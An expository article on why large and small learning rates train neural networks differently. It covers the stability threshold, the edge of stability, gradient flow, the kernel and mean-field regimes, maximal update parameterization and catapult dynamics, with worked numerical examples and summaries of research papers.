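# Why large and small learning rates train neural networks differently

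## Learning rate, curvature and the limit of stable steps

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually starts from random parameters and changes them step by step so that the network's outputs come closer to the right answers on a set of examples. The learning rate, also called the step size and written η, sets how far the parameters move at each step. It is used only during training, but it can affect how well the finished network performs as well as how long training takes. Two runs that differ only in learning rate can fit the training examples equally well and then perform very differently on new ones.

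In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the digit in all but 2.5% of the training images. In the test images, colour is unrelated to the digit. Every run continued until the network classified all the training images correctly. Across learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, test accuracy ranged from 55.7% to 86.4%, and higher rates generally gave higher accuracy. The smaller ResNet-18 showed a gap of about 23 points.

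Large learning rates can also make generalization worse. In *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) trained a linear recurrent network on sequences of at most 17 items. The network reads a sequence item by item and predicts the next item. All runs began from the same parameters and continued until the training error was within rounding error of the lowest achievable value. On test sequences 10,000 items long, the runs at rates of 0.016 and 0.017 predicted almost as well as the best possible predictor. Every run failed when the rate was large enough for training to enter the oscillating phase known as the edge of stability.

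### Gradients, batches and curvature

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) divides a training run into an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The architecture, dataset and task determine the loss L(θ), a number that measures how wrong the network with parameters θ is on the training examples. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape over the space of possible parameters. The learning rate is part of the learning rule, so changing it alters the path training takes across the landscape but leaves the landscape the same.

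The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase in the loss, with a length equal to the slope in that direction. Gradient descent (GD) steps the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here the gradient comes from the whole training set, which takes a lot of computation when there are millions of examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses a small random batch of examples at each step. The average of the batch gradient over all possible batches equals the full gradient, as *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) sets out formally. The gradient from any single batch differs from the full gradient by a random amount, called the gradient noise.

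A gradient describes the slope of the loss at one point only. Curvature is how quickly that slope changes as the parameters move, and the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, describes it. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, though other work has used that word for several other quantities, often in connection with test performance. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses it only for the largest eigenvalue and claims no link to test performance.

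### The threshold on a quadratic

The simplest curved loss has one parameter x and a constant curvature λ: L(x) = ½λx². Its minimum is at zero, so x is also the error. The gradient is λx, and one step of gradient descent gives

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, and after t steps the error is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. It shrinks if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive curvature means η < 2/λ. Take λ = 10, for which the limit is 0.2, and start from an error of 1:

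| Learning rate η | Multiplier 1 − 10η | Size of error after 10 steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.001 | shrinks smoothly |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.001 | jumps from side to side, shrinking |
| 0.20 | −1 | 1 | jumps from side to side for ever |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 2.6 | jumps from side to side, growing |

The loss depends on the square of the error, so the runs at 0.05 and 0.15 have identical loss curves. They differ only in the path of the parameter, which stays on one side of the minimum in the 0.05 run and crosses the minimum at every step in the 0.15 run.

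With many parameters, a quadratic loss splits into separate one-dimensional problems, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian, and the direction with the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate for all of them. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the errors in these two directions by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. At η = 0.11, the multipliers are −1.2 and 0.89, so the error in the flat direction shrinks a little faster than before, but the error in the steep direction grows without limit. Plain gradient descent on a quadratic diverges once the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, exceeds the stability threshold of 2/η. Cohen and colleagues derive a threshold of (2 + 2β)/η for Polyak momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one.

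The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, but near any given point a quadratic with the same slope and curvature approximates it, so the threshold describes what gradient descent will do for a short while around that point. That description may not hold later, because the curvature changes as the parameters move. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the curvature also differs greatly between directions and between layers. When Cohen and colleagues followed one image network along the path that vanishingly small steps would take, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so the largest stable learning rate fell from about 0.3 to about 0.0009. A learning rate of 0.01 would be well below the limit at the start of that path and more than ten times the limit at the peak.

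### What "large" means

A learning rate is thus large or small only relative to curvature, and even then "large" has no settled definition. Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) complain in *Flatland* that its definition varies from paper to paper. At least three definitions are in use, and they place the boundary between small and large at different learning rates.

**Too large for the loss to fall at every step.** Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, define a large step size this way. The standard result behind the definition, the descent lemma, weighs the gain from a step against its cost. Write g for the gradient and λ for the greatest curvature met along the step. Going downhill reduces the loss by η‖g‖², to a first approximation, and curvature gives back at most ½ηλ times that amount:

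new loss ≤ old loss − η‖g‖²(1 − ½ηλ)

If η is below 2/λ, the bracket is positive and the loss must fall. Above that value the lemma gives no guarantee, but the loss may not rise at once, so a falling loss is weak evidence that a run is stable. In the example with eigenvalues 20 and 1, suppose η = 0.11 and the error starts at 1 in the flat direction and 0.001 in the steep one. The loss falls for 17 steps because progress in the flat direction outweighs the growing oscillation in the steep one, and then it rises.

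Galli and colleagues build on the same comparison, but measure curvature locally, by how fast the gradient changes along the next step. In their definition of a sequence of large steps, every step must be at least 1 divided by this local curvature, and a step above 2 divided by it, which overshoots, must recur within a fixed number of iterations.

As the learning rate η shrinks towards zero, the steps of gradient descent approach a continuous path called gradient flow, which obeys the differential equation dθ/dτ = −∇L(θ). Here τ is flow time, and a gradient-descent run covers a flow time equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Gradient descent is the Euler method, the simplest numerical scheme for solving differential equations, applied to gradient flow. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) restates the classical result that the method's error on a smooth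 loss is proportional to η. A learning rate can therefore be too large for gradient flow to approximate gradient descent well.

*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) bounds the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow for multiclass logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss is convex (bowl-shaped). If L is now an upper limit on the curvature and η is at most 1/L, gradient descent stays within ½LηT of gradient flow up to flow time T. Each step adds an error of at most ½Lη², and on a convex loss such small steps do not magnify earlier errors, so the total over T/η steps is at most ½LηT. Neural-network losses are not convex, so early errors can grow and this bound does not carry over.

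The gradient flow approximation breaks down well before the stability threshold. On the quadratic with λ = 10, gradient flow reduces an error of 1 to 0.22 in 0.15 units of flow time. Gradient descent gets almost exactly the same result with 150 steps of 0.001, but a single step of 0.15 overshoots the minimum and lands at −0.5, although the loss still falls. *Fun facts about large learning rates*, an expository article on gradient descent, therefore divides learning rates more finely than into stable and unstable. At "small" rates, gradient descent follows gradient flow, and at "medium" rates it follows a version of the flow corrected for step size. Between 1/L and 2/L, it oscillates but converges on a quadratic. Only rates above 2/L count as "truly large". Under this classification, some papers that use the corrected flow to study "large" rates are studying medium ones.

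**Large enough for gradient noise to matter.** This meaning applies only to SGD, and a rate can be large in this sense while far below the threshold 2/λ. Suppose the gradient error in some direction has variance σ² and is independent from step to step. Each step then adds η²σ² to the variance of the parameter in that direction. One unit of flow time takes 1/η steps, so, ignoring the pull of the loss, the noise accumulated over it has variance ησ². This is 0.1σ² at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.001σ² at 0.001. Smaller steps average the noise away, and larger batches reduce σ² itself. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) points out that gradient flow leaves out both the finite step and the sampling noise, and that neither is a small correction in practice.

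### Many solutions with the same training loss

None of this would affect the finished network much if the loss had a single lowest point, but modern networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. Fitting each example imposes a condition on the parameters. When there are far more parameters than conditions, the solutions typically form a continuous surface.

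*Fun facts about large learning rates* uses an example with two parameters, x and y, and the loss ½(1 − xy)². Every pair with xy = 1 has zero loss. The sharpness at such a point is x² + y², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, ¼). With η = 0.2 the stability threshold is 10, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), but at (4, ¼) a slight disturbance would grow and drive it away. Both points describe the same function, multiplication by 1, so they would give the same answers on any test.

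In the recurrent network that Kamber and Parhi studied, the solutions can make very different predictions on long sequences. The network's prediction is a weighted sum of the items seen so far. Training on short sequences determines the weights on recent items but not those on more distant ones. Kamber and Parhi prove that, if the network's internal memory is large enough, the coefficients that govern how these weights continue can take any values without raising the training loss. The weights on distant items decay in some solutions, while in others they grow exponentially and cause predictions on long sequences to diverge.

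The training loss does not distinguish between such solutions, so the starting point and the path determine which one training reaches. A training method's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is called an implicit bias. Kamber and Parhi warn that such a bias helps only if it favours better solutions. In their experiments, larger learning rates favoured worse ones.

### Comparing runs fairly

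Two runs at different learning rates always differ in other ways too, so we have to hold something fixed to compare them, and the result depends on what we hold fixed.

Comparing learning rates over the same number of steps makes sense when the concern is how much compute training takes. Cohen and colleagues report a small network that needed 3,700 iterations at a rate low enough to stay below the stability threshold throughout, and 1,000 at a larger rate. But equal steps can be badly misleading as a test of what kind of solution each rate leads to, because a thousand steps at 0.1 cover 100 units of flow time, while a thousand at 0.001 cover 1. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) ran learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards for 200,000 steps each. With plain SGD, the smallest of these covers just 0.02 units, and the loss in such runs hardly moved from its initial value. Training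 had barely begun, so the final parameters are weak evidence of where small steps would eventually lead.

*Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) varied the learning rate from layer to layer in image classifiers and trained each for 10 passes through the data. Across 21 combinations of experiment, architecture and base rate, changes in test accuracy correlated almost perfectly with changes in training loss (−0.996). This suggests that the accuracy gains came mostly from faster progress in training, though they could easily have been mistaken for a better kind of solution.

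Comparing runs at equal flow time removes this difference. Lee and Lee found that their low-rate runs nearly coincided when plotted against flow time. *Edge Flow* (2026) reports the same for the early part of training in a small network, where the loss curves separated only as each run entered the edge of stability. A gap that remains at equal flow time suggests an effect of the step size itself or of the noise it lets through. The comparison requires much more computation at low rates, since matching those thousand steps at 0.1 takes 100,000 steps at 0.001.

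To study why networks that fit the training data equally well get different test results, we should compare them at equal training loss. Kamber and Parhi could do this strictly because the lowest possible loss in their setting can be calculated in advance. Image classifiers are harder to match because they usually train on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the network assigns higher probability to the correct answers, even after it classifies every training example correctly. Two networks with 100% training accuracy may therefore still be at different stages of training. Barsbey and colleagues checked for this by continuing to train ResNet-18 until its loss was below 0.00001. Test accuracy barely changed at either low or high learning rates, so unfinished training is an unlikely explanation for the gap they found.

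## What very small steps approximate: gradient flow, kernels and mean-field networks

As the learning rate shrinks, gradient descent approaches gradient flow. A network trained this way can still change a lot internally, because smaller steps mean that more of them are needed, and the total distance the parameters travel depends on other factors. This is easy to miss because much of the best-developed theory of small-step training treats the network as linear in its parameters.

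A network's features are the activations of its hidden neurons, the intermediate values from which it computes its output. In the kernel regime, also called the lazy regime, the features hardly change during training and the network behaves like a linear model. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, they change substantially. Gradient flow can produce either regime, depending on the network's width (the number of neurons in each hidden layer), the size of the initial parameters and the scale of the output.

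### The linearized network and its kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x, and θ₀ for the initial parameters. The linearized network keeps only the first-order effect of moving the parameters:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient here is with respect to the parameters, so the model is linear in θ but can still be a complicated function of x. Every smooth network behaves like its linearization at the very start of training. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) coined "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the network stays close to its linearization until training stops.

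Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the quantity that governs this behaviour. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares the gradients of the output on two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

A large value means that an update which changes the output on x′ also changes the output on x. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors on the training examples, the chain rule gives the effect of gradient flow on the output:

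df(x)/dτ = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

This equation holds in both regimes, but it is generally hard to solve because K changes as the parameters move. If K stays fixed, the equation is linear, and the training error splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix on the training examples. The part with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λτ), so the network fits the parts with large eigenvalues first.

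The kernel regime does not require infinitesimal steps. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error along a kernel eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue, just as on a quadratic loss. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proved that a sufficiently wide network trained on squared loss stays close to its linearization throughout training if the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinitely wide network's kernel. The gap between the network and its linearization shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the width. The kernel approximation can fail when the learning rate exceeds 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the kernel's largest eigenvalue at the start of training.

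In the formula for the parameters, the factor (1 − ηλ)ᵗ goes to zero as training continues at any stable learning rate, and the remaining terms do not contain η. So in the kernel regime, with full-batch gradient descent and squared loss, the learning rate affects how fast training converges but not which solution it reaches. If two learning rates lead to different solutions, at least one of these conditions does not hold.

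### The same flow at two output scales

The one-parameter model f = α(w² − 1) shows how gradient flow can be lazy or not. If w starts at 1, the output starts at zero for any α. Its derivative with respect to w is 2αw, so the kernel is 4α²w². With a target of 1, gradient flow increases w until w² = 1 + 1/α, by which point the kernel has grown by a fraction 1/α.

| | α = 30 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
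| Final w | 1.017 | 3.317 |
| Kernel at the start | 3,600 | 0.04 |
| Kernel at the end | 3,720 | 0.44 |
| Change in the kernel | about 3% | 1,000% |
| Final w in the linearized model | 1.017 | 6 |
| Flow time to reach 99% of the target | 0.0012 | 16 |

Both columns describe exact gradient flow, so smaller steps would not make the second one lazy. When α is 30, w only has to move a tiny distance to change the output enough, and the slope barely changes over that distance. Putting the linearized model's final w into the real model gives an output of 1.008. When α is 0.1, w has to move much further, and the same substitution gives 3.5.

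Chizat and colleagues generalize this into a test. For squared loss, training is lazy if the following quantity at the start is much smaller than 1:

(distance from output to target) × (size of the second derivative of f) ÷ (size of the gradient of f)²

In the example, this quantity is 1/(2α), or about 0.017 for α = 30 and 5 for α = 0.1. If a smooth model's output starts at zero, multiplying the model by α divides the quantity by α, so almost any model can be made lazy. Larger initial weights have a similar effect. For example, doubling every weight in a two-layer network with ReLU (the activation function that replaces negative values with zero) and no bias terms multiplies the output by four. *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (2024) also attributes laziness mainly to the scale of the output at initialization rather than to a particular initialization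 scheme.

Simon and colleagues show the effect in an actual network, using the same two values of α. They trained a "student" network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate a "teacher" with three, on two-dimensional inputs. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew a lot and gathered around the directions of the teacher's neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Their multiplier acts on an average over 200 neurons, so the percentages in the table do not apply to this network.

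### How width freezes features or lets them move

Very wide networks can be lazy without anyone choosing a large multiplier. Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons,

f(x) = s Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

where φ is the activation function, the initial weights uᵢ and vᵢ are random numbers of ordinary size, and s is a scaling factor. Because the signs are random, the sum is typically of size √n. Setting s = n^(−1/2) therefore gives an initial output of ordinary size, however wide the network is.

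*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) works through the first training step under this scaling. The gradient for uᵢ contains the factor s·vᵢ, so each neuron's activation changes by about n^(−1/2), which is 0.01 in a network with 10,000 neurons and vanishes as the network gets wider. The change in the output doesn't shrink with width, because each of the n neurons contributes about s × n^(−1/2) = 1/n, and these contributions all push the output in the direction that reduces the loss. The kernel is built from the same activations and weights, so it hardly changes either. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) also finds, by estimating orders of magnitude, that the kernel's rate of change goes to zero while its size does not.

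Lee and colleagues measured this in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the weights fell as n^(−1/2) in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the layers between them. The kernel's relative change also fell roughly as 1/n, faster than their theorem guarantees.

The mean-field scaling uses s = 1/n instead. The output is then an average over neurons, and it starts close to zero because positive and negative contributions cancel. To bring the output to its target, the neurons have to change by an amount that does not shrink as n grows, so the features evolve. Each neuron's gradient is of size 1/n, and the usual convention multiplies the learning rate by n to compensate. Under gradient flow, this only rescales time. It also does not make the steps large relative to curvature, because the kernel's eigenvalues shrink as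 1/n and the stability threshold on the learning rate therefore grows in proportion to n.

The name "mean-field" comes from physics. When a network's output is an average over very many neurons, it depends only on how the neurons are distributed. In *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020) compare training in this regime to the flow of a fluid of interacting particles. They also find that networks of finite width pass smoothly between the kernel and mean-field regimes as the output scale changes, so a real network can lie between the two.

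An infinitely wide network is therefore not necessarily lazy, as *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also notes. Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on a student-teacher task with 100-dimensional inputs. Wider networks generalized poorly under the n^(−1/2) scaling, but the test error stayed close to zero under the 1/n scaling.

### Maximal update parameterization

In deeper networks each layer needs its own scaling. A parameterization is a rule for how each layer's initial weights and learning rate depend on width. Yang and Hu classify a large family of parameterizations, setting aside those that make training unstable as width grows and those that leave the network's function unchanged during training. In the infinite-width limit of every other parameterization in the family, either the features in the last hidden layer evolve or training follows a fixed kernel,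 but not both. The proof assumes particular smooth activation functions and a number of training steps that does not grow with width.

Yang and Hu keep the steps finite in this analysis. They point out that most earlier work took the infinite-width and continuous-time limits together. The two limits are independent, but taking them together may explain why small steps are so easily confused with frozen features.

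Under the standard parameterization, the default in common software, the largest stable learning rate for a network of width n shrinks as 1/n, and the infinite-width limit is a kernel. Finite-width networks can still learn features under this parameterization. Yang and Hu propose the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which shrinks the initial output weights from size n^(−1/2) to 1/n. For SGD, it also sets the first layer's learning rate to n times the middle layers' rate, and the last layer's to 1/n times that rate. Every layer then changes as much as it can without the activations or outputs blowing up. With one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

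Yang and Hu tested the predicted learning rates on image classifiers with two hidden layers. The largest usable rate fell as 1/n under the standard parameterization and stayed constant under μP. Simon and colleagues note that μP lets engineers tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a much wider one. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers, which rescale updates using the sizes of the gradients. For these optimizers, a nonlinear counterpart replaces the kernel limit, and μP still gives feature learning.

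### Where kernel theory matches real networks

Kernel theory can predict a training run in detail. Lee and colleagues calculated how the outputs and individual weights of a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons would change as it learned from 256 images, and the predictions closely matched the real run. A wide residual network trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 small photographs also stayed close to its linearization. The researchers chose learning rates small enough for the continuous-time approximation to hold. The match improved with width and worsened with dataset size. With cross-entropy loss, the match could become much worse late in training.

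According to Simon and colleagues, the theory can also accurately predict a linearized network's average test error from the structure of the data and the target. Linearized models reproduce some broader patterns too, such as the way error falls as datasets grow. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training an already trained model further) happens close to the linearized regime.

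But the theory leaves out feature learning, so it often overestimates how much data a real network needs. Yang and Hu show that pretraining, in which a network learns features on one task for use on another, leaves the initial random features essentially unchanged in the kernel limit. When they computed word representations for US cities and states in this limit, the results were essentially random, whereas the feature-learning limit separated the cities from the states.

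Chizat and colleagues found large gaps in accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Training accuracy, linearized | Test accuracy, linearized | Training accuracy, standard | Test accuracy, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | 61.0% | 61.7% | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 55.0% | 56.7% | 99.4% | 91.0% |

These figures exaggerate the value of feature learning for generalization, because the linearized networks did not fit their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute the poor fit to poor conditioning, meaning that some kernel eigenvalues are so small that the corresponding errors shrink extremely slowly. They note that a linearized network with a specially designed architecture had reached 77.4%. That is still well below the standard networks, and they conclude that networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit. Lee and colleagues had suggested that a surprising number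 of realistic networks might be in the kernel regime. Their close matches show that some wide networks are, but Chizat and colleagues' results make the kernel regime an unlikely explanation for the success of standard image classifiers.

### Gradient flow can learn simple solutions too

Small steps allow feature learning, so they can also produce preferences that might be mistaken for effects of large steps. The clearest example is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, so its output is linear in the input but not in the parameters. Simon and colleagues describe a classic 2014 result by Saxe and co-workers showing that, under gradient flow, such a network learns the components of its target one after another, starting with the strongest.

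Suppose the target matrix has components of strength s, which are its singular values, and the network has two layers. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the initial weights are balanced between the layers and aligned with the target's components, each component can be followed separately. Let a be the strength the network has learned so far, which is the product of one weight from each layer. Gradient flow gives

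da/dτ = 2a(s − a)

While a is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s, so strong components grow faster than weak ones. Take two components with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at one millionth. The first reaches half its final strength at a flow time of 1.9 and the second at 6.9. At a flow time of 4, the learned strengths are 4.000 and 0.003, so the network is almost exactly a rank-one matrix, which has a single component.

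Learning one component at a time depends on the small initialization. If both components start at 0.5, they reach 89% and 73% of their final strengths by a flow time of 0.5, and there is no stage at which only one has been learned. Simon and colleagues report that greater depth, stronger mini-batch noise and an explicit penalty on large weights also strengthen the tendency to learn one component at a time. They add that wide nonlinear networks in the feature-learning regime often learn this way when the initialization is very small.

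The example involves neither noise nor oscillation, so a low-rank solution from a large-step run is weak evidence that the large steps caused the low rank. A small-step run from the same starting point might reach a solution of similar rank at the same training loss.

### When finite steps follow gradient flow

Real training uses finite steps, so results about gradient flow apply only if gradient descent stays close to it. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Elkabetz and Cohen, 2021) analyses when it does. Where the loss curves upwards, small enough steps pull nearby paths together, which shrinks earlier errors. Where it curves downwards with curvature −m, gradient flow pushes nearby paths apart, and an error grows by a factor of e^(mτ) over flow time τ, or about 22,000-fold when m = 1 and τ = 10.

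Their theorem gives a learning rate that is small enough to keep gradient descent within a chosen distance of gradient flow up to flow time T. The limit is lower when the gradient or the curvature near the path is large, but its dependence on T comes from the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian:

| Smallest curvature | How the permitted learning rate depends on T |
|---|---|
| Always above some positive value | does not shrink |
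| Zero | shrinks as 1/T |
| Negative, −m | shrinks roughly as e^(−mT) |

The last row is a concern because neural-network losses have negative curvature. In networks with three or more layers, the curvature can be arbitrarily negative at some points in parameter space. But Elkabetz and Cohen show that gradient flow avoids the worst of these points if it starts near zero and the activation function is linear, ReLU or similar. It then keeps the sizes of the layers balanced, which limits the negative curvature along its path. The remaining negative curvature fades as training approaches a perfect fit.

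They use this to prove that gradient descent reaches the lowest possible loss in a deep linear network, under fairly restrictive conditions. The network must have a single output and use squared loss, with standardized data and small, balanced initial weights. The starting function must also not point exactly opposite to the target. Their upper bound on the number of steps needed grows exponentially with depth. For three layers, their formula limits the learning rate to less than 10⁻²⁰, even in the most favourable case.

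In practice, much larger steps stayed close to the flow. Elkabetz and Cohen trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits at a learning rate of 0.001, then at rates 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller, and compared the runs at equal flow time. With both linear and ReLU activations, the runs drifted apart only slightly relative to the distance they had travelled from the start. This suggests that 0.001 was small enough for gradient flow to describe these runs well. However, 10,000 steps at that rate cover only 10 units of flow time, and training could depart from the flow later if rising curvature makes the same rate too large.

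## Why a step too large for the starting point can still converge

When a network behaves like its linearization, training on squared loss diverges at any learning rate above 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel at the start. Real networks often train well at rates several times higher. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explained this by what they called the catapult effect. The loss rises for a few steps, and the growing updates carry the network to a region of lower curvature, where the same learning rate is stable.

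### A model with exact updates

Their simplest model is a two-layer linear network of width n, trained on one example with input 1 and target 0. The first layer's weights form a vector u and the second layer's a vector v. The output is f = u·v/√n and the loss is ½f². Any perpendicular u and v give zero loss, so there are infinitely many solutions.

The kernel here is a single number, λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n. At zero loss it equals the sharpness, and solutions exist with every value of λ down to zero. One step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

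u → u − (ηf/√n)v  and  v → v − (ηf/√n)u

Multiplying out the new u·v and the new squared lengths gives exact updates for f and λ:

f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

In the second update, moving downhill shortens the weight vectors and lowers λ by 4ηf²/n. The squared length of the step adds back η²λf²/n, so λ falls overall whenever ηλ is below 4.

With random initial weights of ordinary size, f and λ do not grow with width, so f²/n starts out tiny in a wide network. Each early step multiplies f by roughly 1 − ηλ₀, so the learning rate η determines whether f initially shrinks or grows.

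When the learning rate is below 2/λ₀, the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so f shrinks to zero in a number of steps that does not depend on the width n. Over those steps, λ changes by only about 1/n in total. This is the lazy phase, and kernel theory describes it well.

In the catapult phase, where the learning rate η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, f at first grows and changes sign at every step. Each step also lowers λ, but by a negligible amount until f² is comparable to n. Then λ falls quickly, and once it is below 2/η, f starts to shrink. The term η²f²/n can halt the growth slightly earlier, but it becomes negligible as f shrinks, so f can settle at zero only if λ has dropped below 2/η. f can't grow forever, because λ would eventually become negative, and λ is a sum of squares.

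Above 4/λ₀, every step raises λ. When f is small its multiplier is below −3, so it cannot settle at zero, and training diverges.

For a network with n = 100, f = 1 and λ = 2 at the start, the boundaries are at learning rates of 1 and 2. The updates give:

| Step | Loss, η = 0.5 | λ, η = 0.5 | Loss, η = 1.5 | λ, η = 1.5 | Loss, η = 2.1 | λ, η = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
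| 1 | 0.000003 | 1.99 | 1.96 | 1.99 | 4.98 | 2.00 |
| 2 | below 10⁻⁹ | 1.99 | 6.98 | 1.93 | 38.2 | 2.05 |
| 3 | below 10⁻⁹ | 1.99 | 17.3 | 1.69 | 0.18 | 2.53 |
| 4 | below 10⁻⁹ | 1.99 | 9.99 | 0.93 | 3.32 | 2.54 |
| 5 | below 10⁻⁹ | 1.99 | 0.023 | 0.16 | 54.2 | 2.73 |
| 6 | below 10⁻⁹ | 1.99 | 0.014 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 6.65 |

The run at a learning rate of 0.5 converges almost at once because ηλ₀ happens to equal 1. A run at 0.9 would take longer, but λ would still end at about 1.95.

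At a learning rate of η = 1.5, λ has to fall below 2/η = 1.33 for training to converge. The loss peaks at step 3, when λ is still 1.69, because η²f²/n has reached 0.78 by then. This brings the multiplier on f to −0.76, and since its magnitude is below 1, f starts to shrink. The error is still large enough to reduce λ to far below the threshold, and f shrinks smoothly from step 5 onwards.

At 2.1, the loss twice drops below its starting value, but λ keeps rising. By step 8 the loss is over 3,000.

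### Why the catapult takes about log n steps

Early in the catapult phase, the error grows by a factor of ηλ₀ − 1 per step, and in a network of width n it has to reach roughly √n before λ changes much. This takes about ½ log n / log(ηλ₀ − 1) steps. If ηλ₀ = 3, the error doubles at each step, so a network of width 100 needs about 3 steps and a network of width one million needs about 10. Growth is slower just above the boundary, and at ηλ₀ = 2.1 a network of width 100 needs about 24 steps.

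If the width n goes to infinity while the number of steps stays fixed, f stays far below √n. The curvature then stays constant and the loss keeps growing, so the catapult does not occur in the usual infinite-width limit. Lewkowycz and colleagues let the number of steps grow in proportion to log n, and the catapult still occurs in that limit.

*Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for a model closer to a nonlinear network. The model approximates a two-layer ReLU network but keeps the second-order terms that linearization drops. For one training example and learning rates between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, excluding narrow margins at both ends, the loss rises to at least the order of n(ηλ₀ − 2)²/log n and then falls again. This range does not narrow as the network gets wider, even though a wider network is closer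 to linear within any fixed distance of its starting point. The training path also gets longer with width, so it always leaves the region where the linear approximation holds.

### What the upper limit depends on

The limit of 4/λ₀ doesn't require a wide network. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) derives the exact largest learning rate for fitting a number y as the product of two vectors, for almost all starting points. With y = 0 and the scaling used above, the formula reduces to 4/λ₀ at any width.

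With a non-zero target, convergence also requires a solution flat enough for the learning rate. For the two-parameter loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)² described earlier, every solution has a sharpness of at least 2, so none is stable at a rate above 1. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example at a rate of 0.95 in which the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and training settles where the curvature is 2.01, just under the threshold of 2.11. In the model of Lewkowycz and colleagues, the lowest curvature at a solution is 2|y|/√n, so wider networks have solutions that are stable at higher rates.

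A higher learning rate within the catapult phase does not always lead to a flatter solution. Liang and Montúfar proved that the outcome becomes chaotic when the rate is close to the phase's upper limit. The catapult still brings the sharpness below 2/η, which is low enough for the learning rate η, but starting points in an arbitrarily small region can lead to solutions with any available sharpness below that threshold.

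### Tests on real networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the two predicted boundaries on wide networks trained with SGD and squared loss, estimating λ from batches of several hundred examples. Their tests included a network with three hidden layers of 2,048 ReLU neurons trained on handwritten digits, where 2/λ₀ was 6.25, and a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where 2/λ₀ was 0.18.

At learning rates below 2/λ₀, λ stayed constant early in training and did not depend on the learning rate. At learning rates between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the loss rose and then fell within 10 steps, and λ ended below 2/η. In the Wide ResNet, λ rose before it fell, which the model does not predict.

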